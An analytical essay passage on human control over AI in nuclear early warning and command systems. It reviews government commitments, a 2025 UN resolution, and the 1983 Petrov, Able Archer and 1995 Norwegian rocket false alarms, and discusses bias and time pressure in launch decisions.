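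Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association in Washington, considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient. He worries that leaders with little time could receive a menu of strikes devised by algorithms. Software might already have merged the sensor tracks, ranked the intelligence reports and worked out which weapons could still be used. The president could reject every option, but might never find out if the software had discarded a doubtful radar reading or left out the option of waiting for another satellite pass.

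Neuman's remarks show how easily a human check can become a formality. He told the panel that people must stay in the loop because, if the data are corrupt, "we have no way of actually determining" whether the output is sound. He also said the person's job was to make sure the data were exactly right. To do that, an officer would need readings that the program had not processed, enough time to compare them and permission to delay the warning, because nobody can check the data by looking at the same output.

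Kimball proposes stronger barriers. States would keep AI in early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, so that a program could not start a launch by itself. They would also not use AI to help select nuclear targets, which would keep software from determining the strike options leaders choose from. Neither rule addresses automation bias among the analysts, because a person could still pass a false warning to a president.

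### What governments have promised

Official commitments differ in how much of this process they cover. The table follows the wording of each text, except in the right-hand column, which contains inferences from that wording.

| Text | What people are to control | Does it reach software that informs a leader? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper by France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use | Yes, if the state counts the software's task as critical |
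| US law, 2024 | The execution of the president's decisions | No |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| General Assembly resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear C3 systems, including those with AI | Yes |
| Russian report to a treaty conference, May 2026 | Nuclear weapons in general, with human judgment playing a "decisive role" | Unclear |

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed on 16 November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement, not a treaty. Messmer suggests extending it to all nuclear-armed states, which would help prevent machines from making launch decisions but leave governments free to adopt almost any decision-support tool. The United States went further in its 2026 report to the conference that Russia also reported to, promising a human in the loop for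 "informing and executing" the president's decisions. But Kimball notes that the major nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how to put the principle into practice.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the text of resolution 80/23, makes the broadest demand. Adopted on 1 December 2025, it calls for human control and oversight of nuclear C3 systems and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that rule out machines starting a decision on nuclear use. The Assembly named automation bias among its concerns, but it referred to bias in training data and software design, not to operators trusting automated systems too much. The resolution is not legally binding.

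The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Maÿlis Mennesson and Manoj Harjani of RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, set out some of the objections to the resolution in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026). Russia thought the nuclear-armed states should discuss the matter among themselves first. France, Britain and the United States objected that it ignored the possible benefits of AI for nuclear C3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan wanted it to also cover AI risks outside nuclear C3, and complained that it overlooked differences in how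 states manage their systems and what they disclose. A vote against the resolution is therefore poor evidence that a state intends to delegate launch decisions to AI, especially as several of the opponents had already promised not to.

The Assembly also put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports on a separate forum held in New York on 29 November. Braulio Fausto, a Mexican disarmament diplomat, warned there that the speed of AI could leave leaders less time to deliberate and calm a crisis, although he accepted that it might also help them identify threats more accurately.

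## Human judgment when time is short

Leaders will have little time to decide, even if AI gives them more than they have now. In their 2022 paper, Unal and colleagues examined how people make decisions under such conditions. Deterrence theory generally assumes that leaders are rational, but Unal and colleagues describe nuclear decisions as a mixture of reasoning, intuition, bias and random differences between people. They also consider the duty officers who see the data before presidents do, because an officer's report can escalate or calm a crisis.

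### Reason, intuition and noise

Unal and colleagues draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who distinguished a fast, automatic mode of thinking, which includes intuition, from a slow, deliberate one. Experts often have good intuition because they recognise patterns from experience, but Unal and colleagues caution that not every hunch comes from real expertise. They also cite some less rigorous science, including a link between gut feelings and gut bacteria, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

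Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. It pushes judgments in one direction, whereas "noise" scatters them at random. Two judges giving very different sentences for the same crime is an example of noise. Another would be two officers looking at the same screen, with one reporting an attack and the other a computer fault.

A warning network can also fail even when every part works as designed, because its many parts affect one another in complex ways. Unal and colleagues argue that nobody can list all such failures in advance, so operators should expect some that no procedure covers.

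### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's Oko early-warning satellites. The system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. The console gave the warning a reliability of 3, the highest level. Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites, and they matched.

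Petrov could not confirm the warning by other means, because bad weather prevented a visual check and he had no radar data to support it. Some experts estimate that he had 8 to 10 minutes, and others 8 to 15. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later put the odds that the attack was real at "50/50".

Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews for doubting the warning. He did not think the United States would start a nuclear war with so few missiles, or launch them all from one base. The system's top reliability reading made him more suspicious, because it should not have been possible in those conditions. The Soviet Union had also rushed Oko into service, and he had spent several weeks removing faults from its main computer. He also had a "funny feeling" in his gut. Later assessments attributed the false alarm to sunlight reflecting onto the satellites' infrared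 sensors.

Most of this account depends on Petrov's memory. He kept no log that night, and his superiors reprimanded him for it. The public did not learn of the incident until the 1990s.

Accounts also differ on how much depended on Petrov. The journalist David Hoffman reported that the warnings came so quickly that an alert reached the General Staff automatically before Petrov could judge it. Three technical specialists whom Unal and colleagues cite say only that this was possible. In either case, several higher command centres would have assessed the alarm after him. Soviet forces probably planned to launch under attack, which specialists say meant waiting for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

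Petrov therefore corrected a serious error early, but probably did not prevent a war single-handedly. Unal and colleagues overstate the risk when they write that the alarm "could very easily have resulted in retaliation".

Their claim that political tension made the warning more believable is easier to defend. For example, a hypothetical system might wrongly report an attack on one night in 1,000 and never miss a real one. An officer who thinks the chance of an attack on a given night is one in 100,000 should conclude that an alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real. If fear of war raises the first estimate to one in 1,000, the same alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real.

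Unal and colleagues describe this extra credibility as confirmation bias, but part of it is ordinary reasoning. It becomes bias when an officer, unlike Petrov, stops looking for signs that the alarm is false.

Unal and colleagues also draw their main lesson about AI from the incident, which is that programmers cannot anticipate everything. Oko's designers had not provided for the pattern of sunlight that caused the error. A rule that treated very small attacks as false alarms would have caught it, but software with this rule would also miss a limited first strike, which they acknowledge the Soviet authorities could not wholly rule out.

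Learning systems can also fail outside the conditions they were trained in, so Unal and colleagues want officers who understand the limits of their systems and whose superiors encourage them to think creatively about the results. Petrov knew about specific faults in Oko. An officer supervising a machine learning program might know only how often it had been right, and would have less reason to doubt a high-confidence warning.

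### Able Archer 83 and the Norwegian rocket

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in moving from conventional to nuclear war. It included long radio silences, new message formats and a rehearsal of nuclear launches. Unal and colleagues give both 2 and 7 November as its first day. Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017), a letter to the journal *Survival*, rejects the earlier date, citing a US Air Force report.

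By their account, the Soviet Union responded by moving nuclear missiles to launch sites, sending submarines under the Arctic ice and raising the readiness of air units in Eastern Europe. The American indications and warning system, a network that produces and distributes intelligence, raised no alarm. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who was responsible for US Air Force intelligence in Europe, noticed the activity anyway. His commander asked whether to raise the readiness of American forces, and Perroots advised him to wait and watch. He later said that the network had failed to deliver intercepted communications to the people who needed them.

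Unal and colleagues see this failure as a reason for human supervision of automated warning. But Perroots later wrote that he was "uncertain what advice I would have given" if he had known what he found out afterwards. The case is better evidence of luck than of good judgment, because the missing information may have helped him stay calm, and a network that worked properly might have led the United States to raise its own alert.

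Historians also disagree about how dangerous the exercise was. Simon Miles (2020), in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, finds that the Soviet Union and its allies watched it quite calmly. Many accounts of the scare rely on Project RYaN, a Soviet intelligence effort to detect preparations for a surprise attack, but Miles describes it as little more than a research project at the time. He also quotes future Soviet leader Yuri Andropov saying in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". Other historians believe the two sides came close to nuclear war.

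Unal and colleagues cite work from both sides but consider the dispute irrelevant to a study of complexity. The dispute matters to the case for human control, however, because if Soviet leaders never considered striking first, Perroots's restraint did not prevent a first strike. The American network's failure is useful evidence either way, since the network failed to detect a change in Soviet forces that its users would have wanted to know about.

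The third case happened in calmer times, on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American Trident submarine, and operators at the Olenegorsk warning station mistook it for one. Norway had sent Russia a letter on 21 December with the launch site and expected impact areas, but the information had not reached the operators. According to some accounts, Russia's foreign ministry did not pass it on, while a US senator said the letter got lost in the mail.

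According to Unal and colleagues, the equipment worked but people misread what it showed, the reverse of what happened in 1983. Russia and the United States had agreed only the year before the incident to stop aiming nuclear missiles at each other. Good relations did not prevent the mistake, though they may have made it easier to correct.

In the most dramatic version, President Boris Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase within minutes. A former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age, but Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) reports that officials in Moscow quickly recognised the mistake and stood down. In the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), Pavel Podvig rates the scare "three out of 10" and suggests that officials may have staged the briefcase scene the next day. Vladimir Dvorkin,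 a Russian nuclear expert, saw no danger.

Unal and colleagues report the claim about staging, which they heard in confidential interviews. The rocket incident is good evidence that trained operators can misidentify an object in peacetime, but weak evidence that Russia nearly launched a nuclear strike.

### What the cases show about human control

In 2018, Unal and Lewis wrote that near misses show human judgment to be "vital to reduce misunderstandings". But people remember near misses as successes. Less than four weeks before Petrov's alarm, another misread signal led Soviet officers to make a disastrous decision.

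On 1 September 1983, Korean Air Lines Flight 007 strayed into Soviet airspace because of an error in setting its autopilot. An American RC-135 surveillance plane was flying nearby, and when the two aircraft crossed paths on Soviet radar, the system lost the RC-135 and picked up the airliner. The fighter pilot sent to follow it reported flashing lights, but the officers on the ground did not change their minds and ordered him to fire. All 269 people on board died.

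According to Miles, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence later said that Soviet forces would not have shot down a plane they knew to be civilian, but that "everything pointed in the other direction". However, the plane's lights were a sign that it was civilian, and the officers, who expected a spy plane, seem to have ignored them. Unal and colleagues use the incident to illustrate decisions under uncertainty, but it is also the strongest counterexample in their paper to the idea that people can be relied on to correct a machine.

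A few good outcomes are also weak evidence of how reliable people are. Even if human judgment failed in one serious alarm out of five, three alarms in a row would end well about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Other safeguards might also have prevented a launch in each case, so the people involved may not deserve all the credit.

Luck also played a part. Petrov was on duty only because a colleague was ill, and Unal and colleagues think his scientific background made him more critical of the data than another officer might have been. Such differences in judgment between officers are an example of what they call noise. If the report to Moscow depended on who was working that night, the Soviet procedure was unreliable, even though it produced the right answer.

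Unal and colleagues discuss the role of luck in past crises and concede that human judgment may not prevent every future catastrophe. The false alarm is still a good reason not to delegate a launch decision to a computer, because the computer was wrong at its highest level of confidence. But the cases do not show that an officer will usually notice such an error.

### How time pressure affects judgment

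People under time pressure rely more on fast thinking, so they tend to settle on one interpretation and forget the others. Kahneman wrote that "conscious doubt is not in the repertoire" of this mode of thinking. An officer in a warning centre who feels no doubt has no reason to ask for another radar reading.

Unal and colleagues suggest that Petrov may have made a definite choice without being aware of the uncertainty. That is hard to reconcile with the 50/50 odds he gave and his search for other data. Elsewhere they say, more plausibly, that he used both modes. His expertise was also in the computer's faults, which he had seen many times. Neither he nor any other warning officer had ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so intuition about a real attack would have been much less trustworthy.

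In Unal's two main papers, Unal and Lewis say that the response time would be limited, and Unal and colleagues say that the window in a crisis is small. They do not say that AI shortens the time for a decision. Others, such as the Mexican diplomat Braulio Fausto, make that stronger claim.

AI could give leaders more time to decide, or less. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, analysts need 10 to assess the warning, and forces need 10 to receive and carry out an order. Leaders then have 10 minutes to decide. Software that halved the assessment time would give them 15. But they would lose the extra minutes if commanders came to expect a quicker decision, or if the adversary used AI to attack faster.

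The extra time would also be less useful if people accepted only the advice they wanted to hear. In *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, Pogrebna and Paul (2026) describe a workshop held by the European Leadership Network, a London-based policy group. Military advisers, behavioural scientists, technology developers and others went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technologies. The second added deepfakes, AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruption, and the third also included software that warned participants where bias might affect their decision.

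Participants tended to trust the AI's advice when it matched their own views and to set it aside when it did not. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. Pogrebna and Paul conclude that AI can strengthen or weaken existing biases, depending on how people use it. A leader who already expected an attack might accept a program's false warning but reject its correct report that nothing had happened. Automation bias alone would not explain this, since it would lead the leader to believe both.

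The workshop offers suggestive evidence at best, because Pogrebna and Paul report what participants said about the exercise but no measurements of how well they decided. Every group also played the rounds in the same order, so people might have done better in the third round because they had practised.

### More time and more people

Unal and Lewis propose building more time into nuclear decisions but do not explain where it would come from. A government can gain time by planning to retaliate after an attack instead of launching on warning, if it is confident that enough of its forces would survive. Unal and colleagues note that a Soviet policy of launching on warning would have reduced or even removed the time for checks in 1983. Their recommendations do not call for ending such policies, but suggest only that a collective study of nuclear postures, taking account of bias and noise, might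 be a place to start.

Both papers also favour involving more people. Unal and Lewis want more people to share responsibility for decisions in nuclear command and control, while Unal and colleagues emphasise different kinds of expertise, including civilian and scientific views. They admit that wider consultation could hinder a quick decision, and they list whether to involve more people or fewer among the questions with no definitive answer.

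Involving more people helps only if they think independently. If three officials would each accept a false alarm one time in ten and they judged it separately, all three would accept it only one time in 1,000. If two of them followed the third, the group would be wrong one time in ten. Participants in the 2026 workshop thought a real crisis would encourage this deference. According to Pogrebna and Paul, authority in the participants' exercise tended to go to people who spoke confidently or seemed to have technical expertise.

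Consultation conflicts less with speed if most of it takes place beforehand. Scientists could examine a warning program in peacetime and tell officers which errors to expect, without joining the conference during an alarm. Unal and colleagues also recommend reporting to several chains of command, so that one superior cannot discard important information. An officer could send the same assessment to two centres at once, which need not take longer, although the centres might disagree.

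They want officers to learn about biases and practise critical thinking as well as standard procedures. One model is the surgeon who mentally rehearses an operation and imagines what could go wrong. The comparison has limits because a surgeon performs many operations and sees the results, while a warning officer may never face a real attack. They also mention noise audits. A warning centre could give several officers the same imaginary alarm and compare their reports, which would at least show how much the reports depended on who was on duty.

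Training may be hardest to arrange for the people with the most authority. A later Chatham House paper on behavioural research and nuclear policy drew on 35 former officials and experts from 13 countries. Some former officials said that senior people had resisted training because they thought they did not need it. These former officials expected training to work better at lower levels, and suggested attracting leaders by offering them time with their peers or access to the top decision-maker.

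Direct communication is most clearly connected to the cases. A hotline between Washington and Moscow existed in 1983, but neither side used it during Petrov's alarm or Able Archer. A hotline therefore helps only if officials are willing to use it under pressure. Advance notice of exercises is easier. In early 1984, British officials drafted a proposal for NATO to routinely tell the Soviet Union about exercises with a nuclear element. Unal and colleagues say that NATO now declares all its exercises.

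The Norwegian letter shows that notice also has to reach the right people. Unal and colleagues propose risk reduction centres that would link nuclear-armed states with each other and with states without nuclear weapons. These centres could handle notices of missile tests and clear up misunderstandings below the level of presidents. Russia and Norway had no such link in 1995, or in 2022 when the paper appeared.

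Governments can also avoid sending alarming signals. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Russia cancelled air force exercises and planned missile tests, and Unal and Lewis give this as an example to follow.

The remaining recommendations in the 2022 paper are more about research than crisis procedure. Unal and colleagues ask governments to release more information about past near misses and want nuclear specialists to work with mathematical modellers and scientists who study complex systems. None of the recommendations mentions AI by name. The closest is a call to study whether complexity strengthens or weakens deterrence, which Unal and colleagues say would also help answer questions about emerging technologies.
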